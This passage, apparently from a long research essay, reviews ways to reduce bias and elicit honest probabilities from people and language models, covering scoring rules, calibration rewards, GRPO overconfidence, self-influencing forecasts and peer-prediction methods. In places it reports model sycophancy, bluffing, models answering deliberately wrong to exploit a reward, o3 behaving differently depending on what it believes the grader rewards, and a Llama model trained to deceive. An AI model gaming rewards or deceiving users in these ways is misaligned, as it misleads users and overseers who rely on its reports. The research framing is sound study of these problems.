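Warnings sometimes help, and counter-arguments sometimes work less well than they did in the mock lawsuit. Jeklic (2023), in *Can you trust your lawyer's call?*, found that legal advisers for claimants expected awards 69% higher than advisers for defendants did. Methods that reduced this bias included alerting advisers to it and having them consider the other side's perspective, but none eliminated it.

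Warnings have done little for models so far. A warning about overconfidence had no effect on the forecasts Schoenegger and colleagues collected, and a warning about optimism lowered GPT-5.4's estimates by only a few points in OptimismBench. People ignore such warnings partly because they think the warnings apply to somebody else. Models may instead fail to benefit because the warning includes no facts about the question or the size of the correction needed.

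The experiment on models that comes closest to listing weaknesses is Howe and Carroll's, in which models often explained away principles that opposed their trained answer. The business students might also have explained away the weaknesses in their case, but they listed them before naming a figure, and they were paid for an accurate one. In most of Howe and Carroll's settings, the model gave its answer first. A fairer comparison would ask the model for objections before it answers, then check whether they change the answer.

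### Asking for the prediction before the preference

Part of the desirability bias may come from a drive to be consistent. Someone who has just said that they want a team to win may feel some pull towards predicting that it will. Russo and Corbin (2016), in *Not by desire alone*, tested this by strengthening the drive, not by weakening it. They asked 708 baseball fans which team they wanted to win each game and how likely each team was to win, in one order or the other. Some fans first spent three minutes on a puzzle about a contradiction, which was meant to make them care more about consistency. (It asked why most people now reject the prejudices of a century ago if people haven't fundamentally changed.)

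The bias is the chance a fan gave their favourite team minus the average estimate from four statistical models, in percentage points.

| Question asked first | Without the puzzle | After the puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Which team do you want to win? | 14.6 | 18.6 |
| Which team will win? | 15.5 | 6.2 |

The fans had just read the teams' records and the names of the starting pitchers. Russo and Corbin think fans made their predictions consistent with these facts if they predicted first, but with their preference if they stated that first. A drive for consistency can therefore increase or reduce bias, depending on what a person already has in mind.

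This is of limited use as practical advice. Without the puzzle, the order of the questions did not affect the bias, and fans who predicted first picked fewer winners, allowing for how predictable their games were. The 6.2 figure also comes from only 78 people.

Nobody has shown that models have such a drive, but a model's earlier text does influence what it writes next. A user could try to use this by asking for the model's answer before mentioning their own view, but a wrong first answer may then be harder to correct.

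A small pilot suggests that committing first may help with numerical estimates. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, had GPT-4o mini work out probabilities from short stories. Its average error was 10.9 percentage points when it gave one estimate, 19.3 when it gave five in any order, and 7.3 when it committed to one estimate and then gave five in ascending order. But each condition had only four problems, and there was no preference for the model to be consistent with.

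### Asking for several estimates

Averaging two guesses from the same person can be more accurate than taking one, because some of the errors cancel out. Jeklic had legal advisers try a version called dialectical bootstrapping, in which a person makes a second estimate assuming the first was wrong, then averages the two. Like other methods tested, it reduced the advisers' bias without eliminating it.

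Averaging removes noise, but it can't remove an error that all the estimates share. If every estimate has the same bias b and random noise with standard deviation σ, the expected squared error of the average of n estimates is

b² + σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n,

where ρ is the correlation between the noise in any two estimates. Suppose b and σ are both 10 percentage points. One estimate has an expected squared error of 200. Averaging five independent estimates reduces it to 120, but if the correlation is 0.8 it only falls to 184. The b² term stays at 100 however many estimates there are. To reduce the bias itself, the second estimate has to start from different considerations, which is why the dialectical version tells people to assume that they were wrong.

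When a model writes five estimates in a single answer, the earlier ones can affect the later ones, so they are far from independent. In the main part of the study, Jhang compared this format with a single estimate in six set-ups, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, two settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash and the open model gpt-oss-120b. The tests covered several classic biases, such as hindsight and anchoring, in which an irrelevant number influences an estimate, but not sycophancy or desirability.

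The results varied by model and task. The largest confirmed effect was harmful. After gpt-oss-120b learned that an event had happened, it should have given that event a probability near 100%, but asking for five estimates moved its answers about 10 points further away. The same format moved Sonnet 5.5's answers about 4 points closer to 100%. Asking for five estimates greatly reduced the influence of an irrelevant number on Qwen3-8B, but increased it on gpt-oss-120b.

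A follow-up experiment showed that some of the lost accuracy came from the wording of the request, which changed the estimates themselves. Asking a model to attach a weight to each estimate increased its error on probability problems by 2.75 points. Using those weights to calculate the average, instead of counting every estimate equally, changed the error by only about 0.05.

### Training and feedback

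The Good Judgment Project, led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, entered thousands of volunteers in a US government forecasting tournament that began in 2011. Some volunteers, chosen at random, received less than an hour of training in habits such as starting from base rates. Chang, Chen, Mellers and Tetlock reported in 2016 that the trained forecasters' Brier scores were 6 to 11% better than the untrained forecasters'. Both groups got regular feedback as events settled the questions.

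Feedback helped much less with the football fans Massey and colleagues followed, who stayed optimistic all season. The two findings are compatible because forecasters had no favourite to support in most tournament questions, and training can make people more accurate without making them less wishful when they have a favourite.

Tetlock and Mellers also worked with Schoenegger on the test of forecasting prompts, which included some of the same habits. The two prompts about base rates and frequencies performed best. They did significantly better than the plain request in a simpler analysis, but not in the main one, which allowed for differences between questions and models. A prompt that combined all the promising ideas from research on people improved the Brier score by 0.009, which was not significant. One written by experienced human forecasters made it worse by 0.023.

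Putting debiasing advice in a prompt is a poor substitute for the training the volunteers received. They practised for months and saw their scores, while a model that reads the same advice gets no practice or feedback. Rewarding a model for accurate forecasts over many questions, which changes its parameters, would be closer to the human method.

### Asking outsiders

If wishes distort judgement, people who don't share the wish should judge better. Research on the planning fallacy supports this. People underestimate how long their own tasks will take, while observers predict later finishing times and rely more on past experience.

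Prediction markets should improve on a single observer, because they combine many people's judgements and reward those who correct a wrong price. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Crowds Believe in You*, tested this on 6,150 markets from Manifold, a play-money betting site, in which users asked about their own futures, such as whether they would finish a thesis draft by Friday. The final prices implied that the answer would be yes 49.4% of the time, but it was yes only 45.0% of the time. In markets about outside events, such as elections, the gap was 0.9 points. After adjusting for the markets' size, timing and price, the difference between the two gaps fell to 2.2 points.

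The observers themselves caused the overpricing in markets about people's goals. Nearly all the markets opened at 50%. On the first day, observers lowered prices by an average of 4.5 points in markets about outside events, towards the rate at which such events actually happen, but by only 0.8 points in markets about somebody's goal. Goal markets were overpriced even when the person with the goal never traded. When the question named something the person wouldn't want, such as a relapse, observers lowered the price by 6.4 points, and those markets were not overpriced.

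This could be wishful thinking on someone else's behalf, or observers may have had little information beyond the plan in the question. Neither explanation fits all the results. People who had dealt with the user before should have known more, yet they didn't pick the winning side more often than strangers did. The comparison with unwanted outcomes was exploratory, and the method for finding questions about those outcomes missed about half of them.

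Chen and colleagues show that outsiders can lack a person's information as well as that person's bias. Users' trades on their own goals accounted for 38% of the eventual movement towards the right answer, mostly late on, compared with 9% for the creators of markets about outside events. The study doesn't show that people would have forecast their own goals better than the crowd did, since most users never stated a probability. A statistical correction learned from earlier markets improved later forecasts by only 1.5%, because the prices were poor at separating successes from failures.

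For a model, the outsider could be a second model or a fresh conversation that leaves out the user's opinion. Rewriting "I think the answer is X, am I right?" as a neutral question should remove most sycophancy almost by definition, because researchers measure sycophancy by comparing answers with and without the opinion. Withholding an opinion is also more reliable than telling a model to ignore it.

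However, neutral wording discards whatever evidence the user's opinion contained, and it only works if the rewriting removes the user's assumptions as well as the words "I think". It also can't correct a false claim that reward has taught the model to make even when the question is neutral. A second model trained on similar rewards won't help either. The outsiders on Manifold likewise made the same kind of mistake as one another, even though they had no stake in anyone's thesis.

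### Does a prompt remove the bias or hide it?

A person who wants to win a lawsuit has that wish while judging the case, whereas a model's tendency to agree forms during training, before the conversation begins. This suggests that a prompt can only mask the tendency, while changing the reward would remove it.

Suppose a model endorsed a certain false belief 5% of the time before reward training, and training added 4 to the log-odds, raising the rate to 74%. A prompt that subtracts 4 would bring the rate back to 5%, and the model would answer as if it had never learned the bias. But the rate would return to 74% whenever someone left the prompt out, so in this sense even a prompt that works well only masks the bias.

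The human half of the contrast is less certain. Spamann's students were still biased when they made their predictions after the argument was over, even though they no longer had a side to win for. Spamann notes that this fits an explanation in which arguing a case distorts how people see the evidence, and the distortion outlasts the motive. That would also explain why listing weaknesses works better than a reminder to be neutral, because the list corrects how people see the evidence and the motive that the reminder addresses may already be gone.

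A model's bias is not always as fixed as the contrast implies. Højmark and colleagues found that whether the late version of o3 kept its promise depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded. They changed those beliefs with further training, so a prompt might not have had the same effect. Still, the model responded to the reward it expected in the situation, somewhat as a person's motive does. The bias in Howe and Carroll's models seemed more fixed, since instructions in the prompt had less and less influence as reward training continued.

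Changing the reward may not remove sycophancy either. Huang and Cai found that some of it arises before reward training. But rewarding models for declining unanswerable maths problems restored their willingness to decline, so some habits are reversible.

Others may be hard to reverse because the good behaviour has become too rare to reinforce. In Bottman and Oblomkov's worst runs, the model answered honestly in only about 1% of the cases where it should have. If a trainer then raised the reward for honesty, only about 8% of groups of eight answers would include an honest one. In the rest, all eight would be bluffs with the same reward, so the model would learn nothing from them. A developer might then do better to return to an earlier version of the model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

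## Can a proper scoring rule make a model state its true probability?

A developer who wants honest probabilities from a model can train it with a proper scoring rule, which gives the highest expected reward when the model states its actual credence. Models trained with such rules have become much better calibrated. But the rules guarantee honesty only if nothing else in training rewards what the model reports, and training usually rewards other things too.

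### Why honesty earns the most

Suppose a model's credence in a claim is p and it states the probability q. Let y be 1 if the claim turns out true and 0 if it turns out false. The two best-known proper rules are

Brier score: −(q − y)²
logarithmic score: ln q if the claim is true, ln(1 − q) if it is false.

(The minus sign makes a higher Brier score better, as a reward should be.) The model expects the claim to be true with probability p, so its expected Brier score is

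−p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = −(q − p)² − p(1 − p).

Only the first term on the right depends on what the model states. It is zero when q = p and negative otherwise, so the model's best report is its credence. The same is true under the logarithmic score. Its expected value is p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q), and the slope of that expression, p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), is zero only when q = p.

Under the Brier score, reporting a probability 10 percentage points away from the model's credence adds 0.01 to the expected penalty, whatever that credence is. The logarithmic score penalizes false certainty much more heavily. A model that states 99.9% for a false claim scores −6.9, and the loss grows without limit as the stated probability approaches 100%.

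A reward of 1 for a correct answer encourages guessing, and it doesn't depend on q, the probability the model states, so the model has no reason to say 60% instead of 100%. Making the reward depend on q isn't enough to fix this. Suppose a model earns q if the claim is true and 1 − q if it is false. A model with a credence of 60% can expect 0.52 for saying 60% and 0.60 for saying 100%, so it maximizes its expected reward by claiming to be certain.

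### How a side payment changes the best report

Now suppose the reward also includes a bonus for sounding confident, equal to k times q. With the Brier score, the expected reward is

−(q − p)² − p(1 − p) + kq.

Its slope is −2(q − p) + k, so the best report is q = p + k/2. If k is 0.2, a model with a credence of 50% should say 60%. With the logarithmic score, setting the slope to zero gives

q = p + kq(1 − q).

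The factor q(1 − q) is small near 0 and 1, so the same bonus distorts extreme credences much less. The table uses values of k that have about the same effect at 50%. These values are illustrations, not measurements of any real reward.

| Credence | Best report, Brier score with k = 0.2 | Best report, logarithmic score with k = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15% | 7.9% |
| 50% | 60% | 59.6% |
| 95% | 100% | 96.4% |

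A bonus for agreement works the same way. If the user thinks the claim is true and raters like agreement, the reward will tend to rise with q. Adding a scoring rule to an RLHF reward would therefore reduce this distortion without removing it. Multiplying the Brier score by 10, for example, would shrink the shift from 10 points to 1.

Someone who knew k could correct each report by subtracting k/2. But k probably varies with the topic and the user, because raters' preference for agreement does. With the Brier score, the correction would also fail at the top of the scale, because a model with k = 0.2 maximizes its reward by reporting 100% whenever its credence is 90% or more.

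### Rewarding the answer and the confidence together

The Brier score alone is a bad reward for a model that chooses its own answer and then states how likely that answer is to be right, because the model can get a perfect score by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating 0% confidence. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, showed that this happens. They trained a small Qwen model on maths and reading questions with only the Brier or the logarithmic score as its reward, and its accuracy fell to 0.03% or less on every set of questions.

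Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, avoid this by adding a reward for being right. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), pays

correct − (q − correct)²,

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has probability p of being right, stating p is still best, and the expected reward is then p − p(1 − p) = p². This grows with p, so the model should also choose the answer most likely to be right.

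They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. In two-thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of the paragraphs the model needed, so it often had good reason to be unsure. The table compares the resulting model with one trained using RLVR that rewarded only correct answers. Calibration errors are on a scale from 0 to 1.

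| Model | HotpotQA accuracy (%) | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on six other datasets (%) | Calibration error on six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7 | 0.53 | 53.3 | 0.40 |
| RLVR | 63.0 | 0.37 | 53.9 | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1 | 0.03 | 56.2 | 0.21 |

The RLVR model was wrong on 37% of the HotpotQA questions and had a calibration error of 0.37, so it must have reported near-certainty almost every time. RLCR removed most of the calibration error and lowered accuracy by about one point. When Damani and colleagues trained on maths problems instead, calibration error was 0.26 with RLVR and 0.10 with RLCR, and accuracy was almost the same.

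The improvement came mostly from the reward. RLCR models also write an analysis of their uncertainty before stating a confidence, but asking the RLVR model to do this reduced its error only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model still had an error of 0.09 when told to skip the analysis.

*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extended the reward to several answers at once, each with its own confidence. On a medical dataset, a model trained this way named more of the plausible diagnoses in three attempts than one trained to give single answers. But its first choice was right 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the single-answer model.

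#### Which rewards are safe

Tan and colleagues worked out which rewards encourage both accuracy and honest confidence. Let f(c) be the reward for a right answer given with confidence c, and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. Their conditions amount to

f′(c) = (1 − c)w(c), g′(c) = −c w(c), f(0) ≥ g(0),

where w(c) is never negative. If the answer has probability p of being right, the slope of the expected reward is then w(c)(p − c). It is positive while the stated confidence is too low and negative once it is too high, so the best report is p. The last condition means that a right answer given with no confidence must earn at least as much as a wrong one. Without it, a model can do better by failing on purpose.

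RLCR meets the condition exactly, because right and wrong answers both earn 0 at zero confidence. Doubling the Brier term would violate the condition. If a model's best answer has a 40% chance of being right, giving that answer with 40% confidence would then earn 0.4 − 2 × 0.24 = −0.08 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would earn 0. The deliberately wrong answer earns more on average whenever the best answer's chance of being right is below 50%.

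In the experiments, this reward did the most damage on hard questions, as the theory predicts. On a version of HotpotQA with some paragraphs missing, it cut accuracy from 63% to 53% on easy questions and from 21% to 10% on hard ones, compared with rewarding correctness alone. The model stopped giving right answers on one set of maths problems, but its accuracy barely fell on another, so a developer who tested only the second set would have thought the reward was safe.

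The safe rewards are closely related to the penalties for wrong answers that Kalai and colleagues proposed for benchmarks. In a quiz that deducts t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, answering is worthwhile only when the model's confidence is above t. The examiner could draw t at random after the model states its confidence, and count the answer only if that confidence is above t. If the draw has density 2(1 − t), so that low thresholds are more likely than high ones, the expected score is exactly the RLCR reward. Stating a probability is then like deciding in advance whether to answer at every possible threshold.

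Models trained with different proper scoring rules can report different levels of confidence, even though in theory each rule should lead them to state their exact chance of being right. Some of the rules that Tan and colleagues tested penalise underconfidence more than overconfidence, and others do the reverse. The trained models mostly leaned towards the error that their rule penalised less. Training is never perfect, so the penalties for small errors influence the confidence a model ends up reporting.

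### When the training algorithm distorts the score

The training algorithm can also distort the probabilities a model states, even when the reward is a proper scoring rule. Standard GRPO scores a group of answers to the same question, subtracts the group's average from each score, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) found that this division makes models extremely overconfident.

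The first experiment used a toy model that had to state the probability of a yes for questions in 20 categories, each with its own true rate, and rewarded it with the logarithmic score. With standard GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group, the model learned to state 99% for every category with a true rate above 50% and 1% for every category below it. Removing that division reduced its calibration error from 0.239 to 0.002.

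They then trained Qwen3-4B on experimental results to predict whether switching off a gene would strongly affect a cell. The calibration error was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it. Accuracy was about the same either way, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula that explains this. Dividing by the standard deviation makes training aim for a distorted probability, in which each outcome's true probability is divided by how much the scores vary when that outcome happens. When a model's reports cluster around q, its scores vary roughly in proportion to 1 − q if the claim is true and to q if it is false, under both the Brier and the logarithmic score.

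Suppose the true probability is 70% and the model reports 70%. The weights become 0.7/0.3 = 2.33 for true and 0.3/0.7 = 0.43 for false, so the new target is about 84%. Once the model reports 84%, the target moves to about 93%, and it keeps rising ahead of the report towards 100%. The target stays at the true probability only when that probability is exactly 50%.

Ye and colleagues left out the division when they trained an open model, GLM-4.5-Air, to forecast real events. The model searched news articles published before a given date, stated a probability for each outcome and received the Brier score once the result was known. They used 1,028 events from a prediction market, with several forecast dates for most of them. On new events, the share of forecasts that gave the highest probability to the correct outcome rose from 41.6% to 50.5%. The Brier error, which runs from 0 to 2 when there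 are several outcomes, fell from 0.731 to 0.626. The trained model performed about as well as Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the same tools, but worse than the market's prices.

A forecaster can do badly under a proper scoring rule because it has poor evidence or because it draws the wrong probability from good evidence. To separate these causes, Ye and colleagues gave the original and trained models the same articles, and the trained model's error was about 0.06 lower. Its choice of articles helped less. When various models read the articles it chose, their error fell by 0.011 to 0.016. So most of the measured improvement came from turning evidence into probabilities, the skill that training with a scoring rule is supposed to improve.

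### Training confidence separately

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* argues that accuracy and calibration conflict when one reward trains both. A model's right answers tend to be its more confident ones, so rewarding right answers makes an overconfident model even more confident, and penalising confidence makes right answers less common.

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* finds that RLVR worsens overconfidence, but this depends on the measure of confidence. Averaged over five maths tests, overconfidence in Qwen3-8B rose from 0.312 to 0.362 when confidence was calculated from token probabilities, but fell from 0.426 to 0.363 when the model stated its confidence. The rise fits the earlier point that rewarding correct answers concentrates token probabilities on one answer, whatever the model's credence.

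The proposed remedy rewards the answer and the stated confidence separately, and each reward affects only its own part of the text. The resulting model got 60.8% of the maths problems right, compared with 56.5% for RLCR, and had a slightly lower calibration error (0.128 versus 0.139). In theory, RLCR's reward shouldn't reduce accuracy. It lowered accuracy almost not at all in the experiments by Damani and colleagues, so the conflict seems to depend on the model and the task.

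The separate reward for confidence isn't proper. It increases as the model's stated confidence gets closer to a mixture of two numbers: whether this answer was right, and how often the group's answers to the same question were right. Closeness is measured by the absolute difference, not the squared difference. Suppose 70% of the answers are right and the two numbers count equally. The target is then 85% for a right answer and 35% for a wrong one. A model that can't tell right answers from wrong ones gets the most reward by always saying 85%. The trained model was still well calibrated, perhaps because training stopped before it learned to do this.

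Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, apply the Brier score without reinforcement learning. After the model has answered a question, they read the probability it gives to each possible confidence from 0 to 100%. They then adjust the model to reduce

Σ πᵢ (y − i/100)²,

where πᵢ is the probability of stating i% and y is 1 if the answer was right. They call this the tokenised Brier score. It averages the squared error over everything the model might have said, so the model doesn't have to try out different confidences. The expected score is lowest when all the probability is on the percentage closest to the answer's true chance of being right.

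Li and colleagues trained three models on HotpotQA and tested them on five datasets, including HotpotQA. The average calibration error fell from 0.277 to 0.108 for a Llama model and from 0.439 to 0.188 for a Ministral model. For a Qwen model, it fell only from 0.378 to 0.287, and even on HotpotQA the error was 0.421 after training. The same theorem applies to all three models, so it is little help in predicting how close a particular model will get to perfect calibration.

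### Rewarding what the evidence supports

Scoring rules reward lucky guesses. This evens out over many questions but makes each reward noisy. In *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs*, Sin, Feng and colleagues (2026) instead calculate what the model should believe, given the evidence it has seen.

Models were trained to play games in which they gather evidence before answering. In one, a model lifts cups to find a hidden object. If it has lifted two of four cups without finding the object, each of the others has a 50% chance of hiding it. The simulator can calculate this probability, so it can penalise a guess heavily even when the guess is right, while lifting another cup carries almost no penalty.

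Training raised accuracy by an average of 17.1 percentage points across three models and three sets of tasks. Before each action, the models wrote which answers they thought were still possible. When the evidence was insufficient and they had just listed several possibilities, the untrained models still answered in 3 to 68% of cases, depending on the model and the tasks. After training, they did so in 0.1 to 2.2% of cases.

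But the reward depended only on the models' actions, not on their written beliefs, which did not consistently become more accurate. Sin and colleagues also tried rewarding only the written beliefs in one model. The model's accuracy stayed the same on the training games and fell on the other two sets of tasks. Reporting beliefs accurately and using them well are therefore separate goals, and rewarding one may not improve the other. The method also needs a simulator that can list every possibility, which nobody has for most questions people ask a chatbot.

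### People misreport under proper rules too

Economists have used proper scoring rules in laboratory experiments for decades, and people often report probabilities that differ from their credences. An early explanation was risk aversion. Under the Brier score, someone who states 50% gets the same payment whatever happens, while someone who states 90% may get much more or much less. A person who dislikes risk may therefore state a probability closer to 50% than their credence.

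Hossain and Okui's *The Binarized Scoring Rule* describes a rule designed to work however people feel about risk. It rewards people with a chance of winning a fixed prize instead of with varying amounts of money. Someone who states a probability q that an urn is red wins with probability 1 − (1 − q)² if it is red and 1 − q² if it isn't. Anyone who wants the best overall chance of winning should state their credence.

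Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested whether a proper scoring rule makes people state their true probability. They told students the chance that the computer had picked a red urn, such as 8 in 10, and then asked for that chance, so the students only had to repeat the number. All the students knew that an accurate report gave them the best chance of winning $8, but only some saw exactly how each report would affect their chance of winning.

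| What students saw | False reports (%) | False reports when the chance wasn't 50% (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No figures for the chance of winning | 21.7 | 20.3 |
| Full figures | 41.5 | 52.8 |
| Full figures and a calculator | 32.5 | 39.8 |

So explaining the incentives made people less honest. Most of the extra false reports moved towards 50%, and *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* confirmed this bias in a reanalysis of the data. In another version of the experiment, students learned the figures only through feedback after each round. The share of their reports that were false rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

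The figures show why 50% is tempting. Someone who truthfully reports 80% has a 96% chance of winning if the urn is red but only a 36% chance if it is blue. Reporting 70% changes these to 91% and 51%, which looks like a good trade and lowers the overall chance of winning only from 84% to 83%. Some students said they chose 50% because it guaranteed a 75% chance either way. This is hedging, which means giving up some of the likely gain to do better if the unlikely thing happens. Danz and colleagues measured students' attitudes to risk separately and found that they didn't predict who misreported. When students used the calculator, which worked out the overall chance for each report, their false reports no longer leaned towards 50% but were still common.

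These errors can change what a study concludes. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment on gender and competition. Men were more overconfident than women when participants didn't see the figures, and this helped explain why more men chose to compete. The difference in confidence disappeared when participants saw the figures.

#### Which of these problems affect models?

Risk aversion shouldn't matter much in training, because reinforcement learning adjusts a model according to its average reward. The plain Brier score should therefore work without Hossain and Okui's correction. The division in standard GRPO changes how much different outcomes count, but it pushes reports towards certainty rather than towards 50%, as risk aversion does in people.

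The weak penalty for small errors affects models as much as people. Under RLCR, being 10 points off lowers the reward by only a hundredth of the reward for being right. A small reward for something else, or a little noise in training, can easily outweigh that penalty.

Researchers don't yet know whether explaining a scoring rule to a model would help or hurt. Models can learn from a reward without an explanation. But Højmark and colleagues found that a version of o3 behaved very differently depending on what it believed its grader wanted. A model that has read a lot of human writing might also copy human hedging. Researchers could show models the same payoff figures and see whether they still repeat the stated chance.

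### What good calibration doesn't prove

A scoring rule can be applied only when the correct answer is known. Damani and colleagues had answer keys, and Ye and colleagues used events that had already ended. For many important questions, the answer is learned too late to use in training or is never learned, so developers need other methods.

Even with an answer key, the reward trains a model to predict what the grader will mark as right. If the key contains a popular misconception, the model gets more reward for endorsing it with high confidence, even if it has learned that the misconception is false. Paying partisans for correct answers has the same weakness, because they can give the answer they expect to be marked correct instead of the one they believe.

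Good calibration doesn't show that a model is trying to be honest. A model that deliberately answers every question wrong and states 0% confidence each time is perfectly calibrated. A model can also be well calibrated without distinguishing its good answers from its bad ones. If it is right 60% of the time and says "60%" after every answer, its calibration error is zero.

Good overall calibration can also hide sycophancy. Suppose a model states 80% confidence in everything. It is right 70% of the time when it agrees with the user and 90% of the time when it doesn't, and the two cases are equally common. Overall it is right 80% of the time, so it looks perfectly calibrated, although it is overconfident whenever it agrees. The Brier score would penalize this, because stating 70% when it agrees and 90% when it doesn't would improve the average score by 0.01. Researchers who suspect sycophancy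 should check calibration separately for answers that agree with the user and answers that don't.

A more basic problem is that a stated probability may have little to do with whatever guides the model's behaviour. A scoring rule trains the model to say a number that matches how often it is right. The model could learn this as a separate skill and not use the number when it acts. The untrained models that Sin and colleagues tested often had this problem. Comparing stated probabilities with bets and decisions, as Smolin and Wilder do, would help show whether a model uses the probability it reports.

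It is also uncertain how far the skill transfers. The RLCR model was much less well calibrated on other datasets than on HotpotQA. Damani and colleagues also found that, on unfamiliar datasets, its confidences in different answers to the same question often added up to more than 100%, even though only one answer could be right. Li and colleagues had more success with a change of format. Their models had trained on percentages, but when they used "high", "medium" and "low" instead, their ratings still separated right answers from wrong ones better than competing methods did. All of these tests used questions with known answers, so they don't show whether a model will be equally honest about a disputed historical claim, or about whether its user's business plan will work, where reward for pleasing people may be strongest.

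### Forecasts that influence their own outcomes

The proof that an honest forecast earns the best expected score assumes that the forecast doesn't change the event. That assumption is often false for public forecasts. If a trusted model predicts that a bank will probably fail, customers may withdraw their money and make the failure more likely. Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) analysed what proper scoring rules reward in such cases.

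Suppose the chance that the bank fails is 24% plus 0.4 times the forecast. A forecast of 40% is then accurate, because it makes the chance of failure 24% + 16% = 40%, and its expected Brier score is −0.240. If the model forecasts 20% instead, the chance of failure becomes 32% and the expected score rises to −0.232. The inaccurate forecast scores better because it makes the outcome more predictable, and that gain outweighs the penalty for being 12 points too low.

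Here the higher-scoring forecast also happens to make the bank safer. If the bank were already likely to fail, the model could score better by overstating the danger, which would make failure almost certain.

Ye and colleagues trained on past events, which avoids this incentive because no forecast can change the past. The incentive returns if developers continue training on forecasts that people read and act on before the outcome is known. Developers could reduce it by scoring only forecasts that they keep secret until then, but those forecasts would be of little use to the bank's customers.

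## Can honest answers be rewarded when nobody knows the truth?

A proper scoring rule can reward an honest probability only if somebody eventually learns the right answer. For questions that nobody can check, economists have designed payments based on how people's answers compare with one another. Researchers have recently tried this method on language models, and it reduced deception or sycophancy in some experiments. But the method rewards a model for reporting what it believes, whether or not the belief is true, so it can also reward an error that all the models share.

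### Predicting somebody else's answer

Suppose a website wants honest product reviews and pays reviewers who agree with the next reviewer. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, show why this fails with an example. A product is equally likely to be good or bad. A good one pleases 85% of buyers and a bad one pleases 45%. A buyer who dislikes the product should conclude that it is probably bad, but there is still a 54% chance that the next buyer will like it, so she is more likely to be paid if she claims to have liked it too.

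Their alternative, peer prediction, turns each review into a forecast of another buyer's review. If she reports that she liked the product, the website forecasts a 71% chance that the other buyer did too. If she reports that she disliked it, the forecast is 54%. The website then pays her according to how good the forecast was, using a proper scoring rule such as the logarithmic score. A buyer who disliked the product can expect

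honest review: 0.54 ln 0.54 + 0.46 ln 0.46 = −0.69
false review: 0.54 ln 0.71 + 0.46 ln 0.29 = −0.75

so honesty pays better. She doesn't have to do this arithmetic herself, as long as she trusts the website to do it.

She also has to trust the other buyer to be honest. If all buyers claim to like everything, each of them earns ln 0.71 = −0.34, while honest buyers earn −0.63 on average. Nobody can gain by breaking ranks either, because a lone negative review would earn ln 0.54 = −0.62. So a set of worthless reviews can be just as stable as an honest one and pay more. Koren (2026), in *Theorist Toolbox*, describes this as a general weakness of peer prediction: honesty is one equilibrium among many, and uninformative equilibria can pay at least as well. (In an equilibrium, nobody can do better by changing only their own answer.)

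### The Bayesian truth serum

To make its forecasts, the website has to know how often good and bad products please buyers. Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, removed this requirement by asking people for two things, their own answer and a prediction of how everyone else will answer. The score for an answer is

ln(share of people who gave it / share the group predicted),

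where the predicted share is a geometric mean of everyone's predictions. An answer therefore earns more when it is more common than the group expected. Predictions earn a separate score, which is highest when they match the actual shares.

In the product example, the buyer who disliked the product expects 46% of buyers to dislike it. Buyers who liked it will predict only 29%, so she expects the group's average prediction to be about 37%. She therefore thinks "disliked" will probably be more common than predicted and "liked" less common. Her honest answer has the higher expected score even though she thinks she is in the minority.

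The score can also favour a correct minority. *Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) uses the question "Is Philadelphia the capital of Pennsylvania?" Suppose 80% of people wrongly answer yes and predict that 95% will agree. The other 20% know that the capital is Harrisburg, but they know the mistake is common, so they predict that 80% will say yes. The group predicted about 7% for "no", but 20% gave that answer, so "no" scores 1.11 and "yes" scores −0.14.

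The proof that honesty is rewarded needs several assumptions. Everyone must start with the same beliefs, called a common prior, and differ only in the evidence they have seen. The group must be large, because honesty isn't always the best strategy in a group of three. And each person's evidence must change what they expect others to answer. Otherwise, comparing answers can't show whether they reported their evidence honestly.

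Even when these assumptions hold, dishonest equilibria remain. In the usual version, which weights answers and predictions equally, everyone's scores always add up to zero. A group therefore earns the same total as an honest one if everyone always gives the same answer or, on yes-or-no questions, if everyone reports the opposite of what they believe.

### Scoring models against one another

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied peer prediction to language models. Several models answer the same question, and a separate model, usually a much smaller one, acts as supervisor. The supervisor estimates the probability of one model's answer before and after reading another model's answer. The model whose answer it read earns

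ln(probability after reading) − ln(probability before reading).

For example, if reading the answer raises the probability from 1% to 4%, the score is ln 4, or about 1.39. The roles rotate until each model's answer has been scored on how much it helps or hinders the prediction of every other model's answer.

In the training experiment, Qiu and colleagues damaged Llama-3.1-8B by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. To repair it, they collected answers from four copies of Llama, one of which they had told to deceive, and scored them with a supervisor model of only 135 million parameters. They then trained the damaged model to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each of 120,000 pairs. This recovered most of the lost accuracy without an answer key. Asking a model to judge the answers directly worked less well, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

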